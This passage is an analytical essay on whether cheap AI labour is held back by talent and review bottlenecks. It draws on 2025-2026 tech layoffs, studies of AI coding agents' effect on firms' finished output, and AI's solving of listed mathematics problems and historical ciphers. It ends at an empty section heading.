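A firm can do well after a layoff even if the staff it dismissed were useful. Software keeps earning money after the people who wrote it leave, and people working on a product for 2028 add nothing to sales in 2026. Other employees prevent rare disasters. If a team reduces the yearly chance of a catastrophic failure from 20% to 5%, a firm that dismisses the team still has an 80% chance of avoiding one in the next year. Firms also choose whom to dismiss, so a layoff that does no harm shows at most that the least useful employees were expendable.

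A firm may also gain by dismissing people who do useful work. If someone costs $400,000 a year and produces $300,000 worth of output, the firm is $100,000 better off without them. If AI could do the same job for $10,000, the firm would want it done. Layoffs therefore show that some work is worth less than a person's pay, but that work may still be valuable.

### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

According to NerdWallet's *Meta to Cut 10% of Workforce in Latest AI-Driven Tech Layoffs*, the tracking site Layoffs.fyi counted 122,549 layoffs at technology companies in 2025, down from 152,922 in 2024. These totals do little to show whether companies had run out of problems to solve, because they cut jobs for such different reasons. The largest cut listed in IEEE ComSoc's *184K global tech layoffs in 2025 to date* (2025) was 33,900 jobs at Intel, after years of technical and financial setbacks. A chipmaker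 that has fallen behind still has plenty of problems to solve but may not have the money to work on them. Microsoft had cut 19,215 jobs by October 2025. The next spring, Fortune (2026) reported, it offered voluntary buyouts to American employees whose age and years of service added up to at least 70, whether or not they had work to do.

Compare the Cloud's *AI Drove More Than Half of 2026's Tech Layoffs* (2026) links 90,065 of the year's first 160,377 recorded job losses to AI, including 25,754 at Oracle and 17,094 at Amazon. The AI-linked total includes both jobs that AI took over and jobs that companies cut while shifting their business towards AI. Only the first kind would show that a machine can replace the worker.

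Meta's cut in spring 2026 seems to belong largely to the latter kind. A memo to staff, quoted by Fortune, said the layoffs would help offset the company's other investments. Meta (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $64.6 billion. Its operating profit fell by 37%, but Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) attributes most of the fall to a legal settlement of nearly $10 billion. Meta also spent $34.9 billion on buildings and equipment in those three months, much of it for AI. Even if each of the 8,000 employees had cost $500,000 a year, their combined annual cost would have been only about a ninth of that. Meta evidently thought another dollar was better spent on data centres than on its general payroll. If it was right, then by the definition used here it was short of computing power and had no talent bottleneck among its ordinary staff.

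Block is the clearest case of a company that cut staff and said AI let it manage with fewer people. Its shares rose more than 20% in premarket trading the day after the cut (Kurtenbach, 2026). In August, Dorsey said that Block was developing products faster with little more than half its former staff (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*).

Block's figures are weak evidence that its staff have become more productive. The company aims to double its gross profit per employee in 2026, to about $2 million, but dismissing 40% of the staff would raise that ratio by two thirds even if gross profit stayed the same. Block (2026) also told shareholders that each engineer was making over 2.5 times as many changes to its code in mid-April as in January. If the dismissed engineers had made fewer changes than their colleagues, part of this increase came from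 their departure. The number of changes is also a poor measure of progress. *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* (2026) makes a similar point about counting lines of code, since a programmer who replaces 2,000 tangled lines with 200 clean ones has improved the program but appears to have produced less.

Profits are not conclusive evidence either. Block's adjusted operating income rose 92% in the third quarter, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes this almost entirely to lending through Cash App. New consumer loans grew 40%, to $19 billion, and loan losses also rose. A company can lend more without better software, and it may take years to learn whether the loans were sound.

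The layoffs may also have harmed customers. Insider Monkey's *Block (XYZ) Grew Lending-Led Gross Profit 43%* reports that the US Federal Trade Commission is investigating whether Block gave enough help to people whose accounts it had frozen. No public evidence connects the investigation to the layoffs. But in November Block cut more jobs in customer and risk operations, according to Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, although Dorsey had argued in February that repeated rounds of cuts destroy morale and trust. At most, Block's experience shows that it had more people than its existing products needed. The effect of AI cannot be separated from that of removing duplicate teams.

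### Managers who keep good people to themselves

Able people can also be working in the wrong jobs. *Talent Hoarding in Organizations* (Haegele, 2024) studies a manufacturer with more than 200,000 employees, focusing on over 30,000 office staff and managers in Germany. The firm relies on managers to spot talent but rewards them for their own team's results, so a manager loses out by helping an excellent employee win promotion elsewhere.

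In a survey that 62% of the managers answered, three quarters of respondents reported hoarding talent, for example by discouraging employees from applying for other posts or keeping them off projects where others might notice them. Personnel records also suggest hoarding. Managers gave each employee one rating for the team and another for a wider audience, and those with more to lose from a departure marked people down more in the version that people outside the team could see.

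Haegele measured the effect of hoarding by looking at what happened when managers learned that they were about to change jobs themselves. They then had no reason to hold on to their current team, and applications from its members rose by 78%. People who applied only because their manager was leaving had a 49.1% chance of getting a new position, compared with 27.6% for the average applicant. So hoarding had been holding back people whom other parts of the firm wanted. The increase in applications was concentrated where the incentive to hoard was strongest, and Haegele also tested for several other explanations, such as employees applying because they dread a new manager.

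Haegele's finding is much stronger evidence of misused talent than any of the layoffs, but it comes from a manufacturer. Surveys of other organisations suggest that talent hoarding is common, though programmers may be able to escape it more easily than German office workers by changing employers. Haegele also did not measure how much output the firm lost. When a worker is promoted to another team, the firm gains only the difference between what the new team gains and what the old team loses.

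The finding is not evidence that these employees lacked useful work, since a manager has no reason to hoard someone who contributes nothing. Moving the employee would benefit the firm but not the manager who could arrange it, so this is a case of people not gaining from solving a problem. Cheap AI might give managers less reason to hoard staff, since 68% of managers in the survey said they would do more for their employees' careers if it were easier to replace those who left.

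### Signs of scarcity

In 2025 Meta reportedly offered leading AI researchers between $200 million and $500 million each (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025, *AI Spillover is Different*). That October it laid off more than 600 people from its AI division. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that hiring the best people does not ensure that a company can use what they know. In job records from about 16,000 American firms, they found that companies became more productive when they hired AI workers from firms that had few layers of management and ran quick experiments. Hiring from other firms brought little benefit. The data end in 2023, so they can't show whether Meta's offers were worth the money, but they suggest that an AI researcher's value depends partly on where that person learned the work.

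Some companies also pay researchers not to work. Under "garden leave", an employee who has resigned stays on the payroll for a time but may not start a new job. Truth on the Market mentions reports of elite AI scientists spending a year on garden leave. The employer gets no work from them, so it must expect to benefit from delaying a rival or from letting the researcher's knowledge of its plans go out of date. This is good evidence that such researchers are scarce and that the rival has a use for them. It does not show that the old employer had run out of problems, because the researcher chose to leave. Society loses the work they could have done in that time, and Shaolong Wu and Zefan Qian, who accuse large firms of hoarding researchers, want limits on the practice.

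Few people outside the leading AI companies appear to have strong technical research skills in machine learning, the technique behind modern AI. Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026), in *How much technical talent is there?*, used CVs on LinkedIn to look for them at 403 firms that offer machine learning consulting and together employ 3,269,000 people. They estimated that about 1,121 of these employees, or one in 2,900, have such skills, with an 80% chance that the true number lies between 252 and 3,165.

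Even that wide range may be too narrow. In tests on 585 CVs that two people had rated by hand, the method found 79% of the qualified people and wrongly accepted 7.4% of the others. If it wrongly accepted the same proportion of 3.3 million employees, it would pick out about 240,000 unqualified people, so the final figure depends heavily on how the researchers corrected for such errors. The method also found only nine machine-learning researchers among Anthropic's 2,000 employees, which is far too few. The share is a poor measure of how able the other employees are, because consulting firms hire most of them for different work.

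A practical test found real technical skill at some firms. Eight firms spent three days adding a method that makes an AI model forget selected information to an existing program. Three scored above 90%, two earned a conditional recommendation and three failed. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, leading AI models at the time but now well behind, scored between 30% and 40%. The firms charged up to $350 an hour, or about $700,000 for a full working year. That is a small fraction of what Meta offered, so the highest bidders must have been paying for more than the ability to carry out a hard technical task.

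### Short of a few people, overstaffed with many

A company can badly need one kind of worker while having too many of another. Suppose it has five research leaders and 80 engineers. Each leader can find and direct worthwhile projects for ten engineers, and an engineer on such a project produces $1 million a year. The company then has useful work for only 50 engineers, so 30 are idle. An 81st engineer would add nothing, but a sixth leader would add $10 million a year by putting ten of the idle engineers to work. The company would be right to lay off engineers while bidding several million dollars for a leader.

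The gap widens when the company needs only one solution. Meta's apps have 3.6 billion daily users, so even a slightly better way of choosing what to show them is worth a great deal. The second-best method is worth nothing once the company has the best one. Ten good designers may therefore be worth much less than one exceptional designer. Meta's behaviour in 2025 is consistent with this pattern, but also with overpaying for famous names.

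Schons and colleagues noticed something similar during their trials. Even very competent firms that could solve difficult problems preferred to have someone from outside, such as a senior researcher, set the goals and direct the work. In the example of the 80 engineers, AI that can only carry out projects would save the company some wages without raising its output, but AI that could also find ten good projects, as a leader does, would put the idle engineers to work.

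## What AI coding tools did to programmers' output and to firms' output

Since 2022, companies have been able to buy AI that writes code but does little to decide which projects are worth doing. This lets researchers measure pass-through, the share of a worker's productivity gain that appears in the whole firm's output. If programmers write 20% more code and their firm finishes 10% more software, pass-through is one half. Programmers who use AI agents now clearly produce more code. But in the largest study of firms, the amount of work they finished did not measurably rise, and much of the extra code seems to have been held up in review.

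### Early trials

In an experiment described in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues asked developers to write a simple web server as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot, which at the time mainly suggested code as a person typed, finished 55.8% faster than those without it. The task was short and self-contained and involved no colleagues, so it was close to the ideal case for such a tool.

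Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, studied developers' ordinary work instead. Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company each gave a similar assistant to randomly selected developers. Across the three experiments, which covered 4,867 people, those with access completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was about 10 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be from 6% to 46%.

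Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the summary of METR's early 2025 trial, which found that developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they had expected it to save them time. The 16 developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They knew their projects very well, so an assistant had less to offer them than it would offer a newcomer.

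All these results are now out of date. The tools in the first two trials completed lines of code, and METR's developers mostly used models from 2024 and early 2025. Today's agents can take a description of a task, write the code, test it and submit the result.

### Newer agents

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also been in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less. Neither result rules out zero effect, and METR thinks both probably understate the gain. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made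 people less willing to accept the restriction. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it unclear how long a task had taken them.

People who refuse to give up a tool probably find it useful, but their refusal does not show how useful it is. The largest studies of newer agents therefore use records of ordinary work. They mostly count pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a programmer submits for others to check. Once a reviewer approves a pull request, the programmer can merge it into the main program.

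*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft, which introduced two agents widely in early 2026. Engineers who were using an agent in the second week of January merged 24% more pull requests over the next four months than their earlier record and the output of non-users would predict. The gain did not clearly fade, and it came on top of any gain from older AI tools. The researchers work for Microsoft, which owns the maker of one of the agents. Their calculation showed no effect when they repeated it with a false starting date, as a sound method should. A bigger doubt is that keen early users may gain more than their colleagues would.

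In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) study a medium-sized software company whose technology chief, in June 2025, gave its engineers a year to double the number of pull requests they merged. The average developer submitted 21 a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. Part of this increase occurred across the company, whether or not people used AI. After allowing for that, He and colleagues attribute a rise of about 46% to AI. Two other methods put the average effect of adopting AI at 14% and 18%, but neither result was conclusive. He and colleagues argue that these methods miss gains that grow with use.

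The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, even though the company's target for the number of pull requests could have encouraged smaller ones. Developers also submitted about twice as many new features. By April 2026 the company was spending $856 a month per developer on its main AI tool, or about $19 per pull request, which is very little compared with an engineer's pay.

AI raised output by 44% in codebases created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance. AI slowed down the developers in METR's study, who were also working on old projects. The newer codebases also use more modern technology, which may explain the difference better than age does. But if old code generally limits what agents can do, cheap programming will help a start-up more than an established firm with millions of lines of code to maintain.

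### What 718 firms finished

More pull requests are useful to a firm only if they lead to more or better software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) examines whether they do. Its data come from Jellyfish, a company that sells measurements of engineering teams, and cover 300 million work events, including code changes, meetings and progress on assigned tasks, at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026.

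The firms adopted AI at different dates, which allows a difference-in-differences comparison. This takes the change in output at firms that have adopted a tool and subtracts the change over the same period at firms that have not yet done so. The result is the effect of the tool, provided that output in both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Chen and Stratton consider this assumption plausible because security checks, legal approval and pilot projects delay some firms much longer than others, for reasons that have little to do with growth.

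They measured finished work by counting "issues" and "epics" in the firms' task-tracking systems. An issue is a single piece of work, which counts as resolved when its code goes into use, and an epic is a whole feature or project.

| Measure | After adopting AI assistants | After adopting AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | Up 12%, not significant | Up 30% |
| Commits | Up 9% | Up 20% |
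| Pull requests | Up 5%, not significant | Up 23% |
| Issues and epics resolved | No significant change | No significant change; a rise above 12% ruled out |
| All employees | No significant change | No significant change; a fall above 2.9% ruled out |
| Engineers | No significant change | No significant change; a fall above 13.8% ruled out |

Agents may still have increased the firm's output. The estimates for finished work were slightly positive, and a true increase of 10%, nearly half the 23% gain in pull requests, would fit the data. If finished work had also risen by 23%, the increase would have been visible.

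The gap also does not seem to come from firms taking on bigger tasks. Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and the average predicted time did not change after firms adopted agents. But after adoption, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the code for revision.

### How review can cancel the gain

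Chen and Stratton explain the result with a model in which AI affects both how much code engineers write and how good it is. If the code gets worse, each change takes longer to review, and there are also more changes to review.

Suppose a team spends 200 hours a week writing code and 60 hours reviewing it. Each change takes four hours to write and one hour to review, and 20% need a second one-hour review, so the average change needs 1.2 hours of review. The team finishes 50 changes a week. An agent then cuts the writing time to three hours per change, but its code is harder to follow. Each review now takes 1.1 hours and 30% of changes need a second one, so the average change needs 1.43 hours of review.

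| | Without AI | With AI, same division of hours | With AI, hours moved to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours spent writing | 200 | 200 | 176 |
| Hours spent reviewing | 60 | 60 | 84 |
| Changes written | 50 | 67 | 59 |
| Changes finished | 50 | 42 | 59 |

If the team divides its time as before, it writes a third more code but finishes a sixth less work. If it moves 24 hours a week from writing to review, it finishes about a sixth more. A study that combined both kinds of team could find a large rise in code and almost no rise in finished work.

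The solution looks easy in this example because anyone on the team can review code. In a real firm, only a few senior engineers may know a system well enough to approve changes to it. The firm is then short of people who can review code, even if it has more than enough people to write it.

### Tickets, timing and slow adjustment

Chen and Stratton's count of issues has weaknesses as a measure of output, because teams decide for themselves how to divide work into issues and the count does not capture better testing or fewer faults. Jellyfish, commenting on an earlier version of the study, suggests that engineers may spend the time they save on extra tests, more careful reviews or repairs to old code. This work could be worth a lot to a firm even if it adds no features.

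The study may also understate what agents can do for a firm that uses them heavily, because a firm counts as an adopter even if many of its engineers ignore the tool. At the company that set out to double its pull requests, the heaviest users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, though naturally productive people may have used AI more.

The most important limitation is probably that the data end in March 2026, when agents were still new at many of the firms. The company in He and colleagues' paper had bought AI tools for its engineers with no spending limit, but it did not approach its target until April 2026, ten months after setting it. Agents have also improved since then.

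Firms usually have to reorganise before they benefit from a new technology. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews with people at 58 companies that use its model Claude, found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. Anthropic has an interest in telling customers that the benefits will come if they change enough, but Mert Demirer, an independent economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gives similar advice. He told Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, that firms should make their teams smaller and move people to the later stages of development, such as merging and releasing software.

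Some delays come from outside the team. In *What are the barriers to productivity growth at tech companies?* (Varun, 2026), a data scientist describes moving a dashboard to a new data source. AI can quickly work out why two database queries give different answers, a task that used to take hours. But the job also involves meeting with the engineers who run the new system, getting a colleague's review and sometimes asking another team to add a missing feature. A firm can shorten these waits only by changing how its teams work together.

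### From lines of code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how much of the gain remains at each stage of development. The study covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer a year earlier. Interactive agents, which edit code alongside the developer, raised the number of lines changed by 741%, but the number of releases, or finished versions of a program, by only 20%.

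In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. Let G be the output of one stage as a multiple of its level before AI. With the values that fit the data best, the output of the next stage is:

G(next) = [0.75 × G^(−3) + 0.25]^(−1/3)

The 0.25 inside the brackets is the weight of human effort, which stays the same. The exponent of −3 corresponds to θ in the models of research, so this is a stronger bottleneck than the −1 that Benjamin Jones assumes. Demirer and colleagues chose these values to match the effects of autocomplete, which helps only with writing code. The table compares their measurements with the equation's results for autocomplete and for an imaginary tool that writes unlimited code for free.

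| Increase in | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, model | Unlimited free code, model | Interactive agents, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% | 228% | No limit | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 55% | 59% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 32% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 20% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 13% | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 9% | 20% |

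If the model is right, unlimited free code would raise releases by only about 9%, hardly more than autocomplete already did. Interactive agents did better because they also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests. This supports Jones's conclusion that the number of tasks machines can do matters more than how well they do each one. It also means the gap between code and releases could shrink quickly if agents learn to test, review and release software.

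The model is very simple, and the true pass-through could be higher or lower. A release that contains three times as many improvements still counts as one release, so the 20% may understate the gain. On the other hand, people may start using an agent just as they begin a busy period. Demirer and colleagues checked this with Docker, a programming tool without AI, whose new users still made 23% more commits months later. That is much less than the 109% for agents, but it suggests that timing could explain part of the measured effect.

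The equation also assumes that human effort limits releases. If developers instead had few ideas worth releasing, the measured gains would shrink from stage to stage in the same way. Telling these explanations apart requires evidence on what happens when review takes less effort, and on whether teams have work waiting.

### Letting AI review the code

At the company in He and colleagues' study, pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. AI systems reviewed 84% of pull requests, up from about 19%, while people reviewed 68%, down from 89%. People also looked less closely, commenting on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%, and much of their extra work consisted of approving code without comment.

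The code did not get visibly worse. Developers did not undo merged changes more often, and the number of later fixes stayed flat. AI review may have caught the faults that people used to catch, or human comments may have prevented fewer faults than engineers believe. The damage may also take longer to appear, because code that works but that nobody understands may cause trouble only when someone has to change it two years later.

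Other firms seem to have fared worse. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data from Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than output. The rise in incidents is harder to dismiss than the rise in review time, because incidents affect customers. Still, if incidents were rare to begin with, a large percentage increase can do little harm, and the teams that adopted AI fastest may also have taken on riskier work.

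Claims about AI review also depend on what people count. Jellyfish reports that its own engineers doubled their pull requests after turning on an AI reviewer, but the average pull request shrank from 1,481 lines to 268, so they submitted only about a third as many lines in total. Jellyfish says the developers were not doing more work, only dividing it into smaller pieces. This could still be a real improvement, because small changes are easier to check and safer to release.

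Even perfect AI reviewers might only move the delay to another step. A developer who blogs as jeremydmiller (2026) and owns a programming-tools company reports that the bottleneck there is now automated testing. Each change to one of the company's programs has to pass 46 sets of tests on GitHub's computers. AI helped write many of these tests, and GitHub has restricted how many computers each customer can use at once. The company is therefore short of computing power, which is easier to buy than an experienced reviewer is to hire.

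So AI can relieve the shortage of reviewers, at least for a firm willing to release code that no person has checked. Whether this is safe depends on the product. A company that makes customer-service software can correct most mistakes the next day, but a mistake in pacemaker software could kill someone before anybody notices.

### Have firms run out of things to build?

If firms had run out of useful software to write, faster coding should leave engineers with less coding to do. Chen and Stratton tested this in *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, using descriptions of about 17 million issues at 500 firms. Before firms adopted AI assistants, 54% of an average engineer's tasks were the kind AI can speed up, such as changing a user interface or tidying old code. Afterwards that share rose by one percentage point, so managers evidently found more coding for their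 engineers to do.

This evidence counts against the idea that firms have no more code to write, though it covers only the tools that came before agents. It doesn't show that the extra code was worth much. Jellyfish suggests that many companies are cautious and use AI to work through minor bugs and maintenance instead of building important new features. A firm can have thousands of such tasks waiting because none was ever worth an engineer's time, and finishing each one may add very little.

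A team can also run out of work that is ready to start. *Seeing the bottlenecks in the software factory* (Cate, 2026) describes a team whose agents complete about two pull requests an hour, including at weekends. While Cate was travelling and not creating new tasks, the column of tasks marked as ready emptied. The team still had plenty of ideas, but its larger features were waiting in another column because each needed a written specification that a person had reviewed. Cate worked on this step and on finishing stalled tasks, and expected output in November to be about double that of September or October. This is one team's own account, but it shows how a team can run out of ready tasks because it has too few people to define problems, even when there are many problems to solve.

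A firm that needed only a fixed amount of software would dismiss programmers as each became more productive. Chen and Stratton found no significant fall in the number of engineers, although their data cannot rule out a fall of up to 13.8%. The companies in Anthropic's interviews described few layoffs but said they were hiring less. According to *Vibe Coding*, Shopify requires teams to show why AI cannot do a job before they ask for more staff.

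Nationally, too, the number of Americans in jobs that involve a lot of programming has kept growing, but much more slowly since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, according to *AI and Coder Employment*, a Federal Reserve paper. The paper rules out the explanation that programmers happened to work in declining industries. AI may still not be the main cause, because the slowdown began when the available tools could do little more than complete lines of code. Technology firms had also hired heavily during the pandemic, and some were already correcting for it.

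### New apps and their users

Cheap programming might do more for people who could never afford a programmer than for firms that employ thousands of them. App store records show that a great deal of new software is being built. Demirer and colleagues found that developers added 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month to Apple's store from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in 2026. On Google's store for Android phones, the number of new apps fell over a long period to about 42,000 a month in January 2025, and has since recovered to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, had no such growth.

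Store records do not show how many of these apps came from newcomers. Other evidence suggests that AI helps people who used to write little code. In Demirer and colleagues' study, less active developers had larger percentage gains. At the company that tried to double its pull requests, AI raised managers' output by 86%, about twice the gain of senior engineers. But these people already worked with software, so they are only a rough guide to what a shopkeeper or a nurse could build. The rise in apps also does not establish that more people are founding companies.

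The extra apps have found few users so far. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The total did not rise in any of the stores, and the share of apps with almost no audience grew. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% in January 2025 to 86% later that year.

Demirer and colleagues go too far in concluding that the new apps have not benefited consumers much, even by giving them programs that suit them better. If the number of new apps doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number that reached ten ratings would still have risen by a third. Some people may have found an app that suited them better than any earlier one, even though total use stayed the same. The figures also leave out software that companies build for themselves, and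 a program that a shopkeeper writes to manage one shop is useful even if nobody else uses it.

Yet most of the new apps seem to have attracted hardly any users. Their makers may have judged badly what to build, choosing problems that few people have. Or the apps may be useful but hard to find among 100,000 others, since people have no more time to try new apps than before. An app store could test these explanations by promoting a random selection of obscure new apps and checking whether the people who installed them were still using them a month later.

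## Mathematics, codebreaking and laboratory science after thinking became cheap

People who build apps have to guess what users want, but mathematicians had already published lists of unsolved problems they thought worth solving. In 2026 AI systems worked through large parts of these lists. Drug researchers and materials scientists also have long lists of unsolved problems, but they cannot accept an answer until somebody has tested it on a patient or a specimen.

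### Four thousand open problems

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers, all produced by one unreleased model. The company had given the model about 4,000 open problems and sorted the results into 372 families, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). TechSpot also reports that the results include advances related to the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous problem in mathematics. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that a human who had done this would have earned "an instant Fields Medal". The average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*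 (2026).

This is the clearest case of a talent bottleneck in any field so far. OpenAI added only thinking that autumn, without new instruments or data, and hundreds of open problems were solved. The arrival of Soviet mathematicians in the 1990s had no such effect, but they needed university posts, which a model does not. This also fits Jones's prediction that pure mathematics would be among the fields to gain most.

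Most of the problems remained unsolved, however. The release contains about one family of results for every eleven problems. If the failed attempts took as long as the successful ones, the model thought for some 12,000 hours, or 32 hours for each family. That is still very cheap, but some problems need far more computing. OpenAI used as many as 10,000 agents and millions of dollars of computing to settle the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down.

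Perhaps many of the problems were open only because nobody had tried hard to solve them. In August OpenAI had published ten other results, which its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes as answers to questions on which the main result had not improved for at least a decade. A question can go that long without progress because everyone who tries it fails or because everyone is busy with something else. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* tries to rule out the second explanation by listing only problems that professional mathematicians have attempted without success. The difference matters little to an employer, since additional able workers would have helped in both cases. It matters more for judging whether AI is better than the best mathematicians or just has more time.

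### Broken records and old ciphers

A public table of graphs provides a longer record. A graph here is a set of points joined by lines. The degree–diameter problem is to find the graph with the most points, given limits on how many lines may meet at a point (the degree) and how many steps may separate any two points (the diameter). If the limits are three lines and two steps, the largest graph has ten points. Any point has three neighbours, and each neighbour leads to two more points, which gives 1 + 3 + 6 = 10. For most larger limits nobody knows the answer, so mathematicians use the table to record the largest graphs found so far.

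The table covers 126 combinations of degree and diameter. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026) counted 192 records replaced between January and 7 October 2026, spread over 80 of these entries. Those 80 entries changed 2.4 times each on average, so some of the new records lasted only months. DeBardeleben warns that the history of older records is incomplete and that the timing does not prove AI caused the burst. The count also treats a graph with one extra point the same as a graph twice the size. Even so, people had been free to improve these entries for years, and anyone with a computer can check a new one.

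In the same months, people using general-purpose AI models solved dozens of historical ciphers, AFP reported in *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (October 2026). Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said most of those on it had been solved since mid-September. Carter Church, an engineer, took six hours to decipher an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

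The ciphers suggest a different kind of shortage from the one in mathematics. Skilled codebreakers existed, and the old letters were worth deciphering, but few archives would have paid an expert to spend weeks on a single one. Once a letter took only an evening's work with a chatbot, amateurs cleared the backlog. The letters resemble the minor bugs that software firms left unfixed until AI could fix them cheaply, and hundreds of such solutions can together be worth less than one important theorem.

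### Somebody had to write the lists

In all three cases, before the machines began, people had chosen the questions, stated them exactly and agreed on how to recognise an answer. A wrong key to a cipher usually gives nonsense, for example, and a program can measure a graph. Epoch AI accepts only problems whose solutions a program can verify and, according to its *About FrontierMath*, relies on mathematicians, including an editorial board, to judge how significant each one is. OpenAI's 4,000 problems were likewise open questions from a literature that people had written. These successes show that organisations with a good list of problems can use a great deal of cheap talent. They are weak evidence about organisations that lack such a list, which is the situation the sceptics describe.

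A field can run out of listed problems that AI is able to solve. Suppose a field has 1,000 listed problems, adds 50 new ones a year, and acquires an AI that can solve half of the problems it tries. The AI solves about 500 in the first year and 25 a year after that, unless it improves or people find good questions faster. The pace in 2026 may therefore not predict the pace in 2030.

Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, argues in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) that mathematicians' good open problems are now "being mined in a non-renewable fashion". He says a rumour that someone is working on a question can set off a huge AI effort to finish it first, before the original project has developed fully. Researchers would then have a reason to keep promising questions to themselves, which would create a shortage of shared problems. This shortage is a forecast, and nobody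 has yet measured whether mathematicians have become more secretive. AI may also learn to pose good questions, since that too is cognitive labour.

### The medallists' objection

Three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics. By 16 September more than 7,200 people had signed it. The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but they argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding, and that mass-produced answers could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. Cornelißen (2026), in *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*, explains their reasoning: famous problems served as markers of progress because whoever solved one had usually found a new method along the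 way.

Tim Gowers, another Fields medallist, gives an example of what a failed attempt can teach. At about eleven, Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes. The cubes are 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 and so on. The gaps between them are 7, 19, 37 and 61, the gaps between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next gaps are all 6. Gowers noticed that repeating this with other powers also leads to a constant gap, which is 24 for fourth powers. This did not prove the theorem, but it made a later part of school mathematics much easier to understand. A child who could have asked for the proof would have got it without discovering this pattern.

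Yet Gowers did not sign the letter. *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) attributes this to a difference among mathematicians. Some solve problems in order to understand, while others, including Gowers, seek understanding largely in order to solve problems, and neither approach is wrong.

Other critics applied the charge to mathematics itself. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) includes a reply by M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, who agrees that understanding matters most but points out that universities have long rewarded the number of papers. Doğan argues that it would be strange to build institutions around output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. In the other reply, Timothy Nguyen, who works for Google DeepMind and so has an interest in the matter, notes that mathematicians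 routinely use theorems they have never fully understood. In *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, Pachter (2026) adds that the profession has not taken good care of its students and ideas either.

Doğan's point is the most damaging, because it means the profession itself had been using solved problems to measure talent. But it does not answer the medallists' argument. If the measure was a proxy, it worked tolerably while people had to understand a proof to find it. With AI, they can find one without understanding it. Similarly, in software, lines of code were a rough guide to finished work until machines could write unlimited amounts of code.

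How much the loss of understanding matters depends on what the proof is for. An engineer who needs to know whether an algorithm always works can use a checked proof without following it, but a field that depends on new questions needs people who know why the proof works. These two needs don't always conflict. In May, OpenAI's model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, and the company says the disproof has already inspired further work in mathematics and computer science. If that is typical, machine proofs can add to human understanding as well as replace it.

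### Checking, explaining and absorbing

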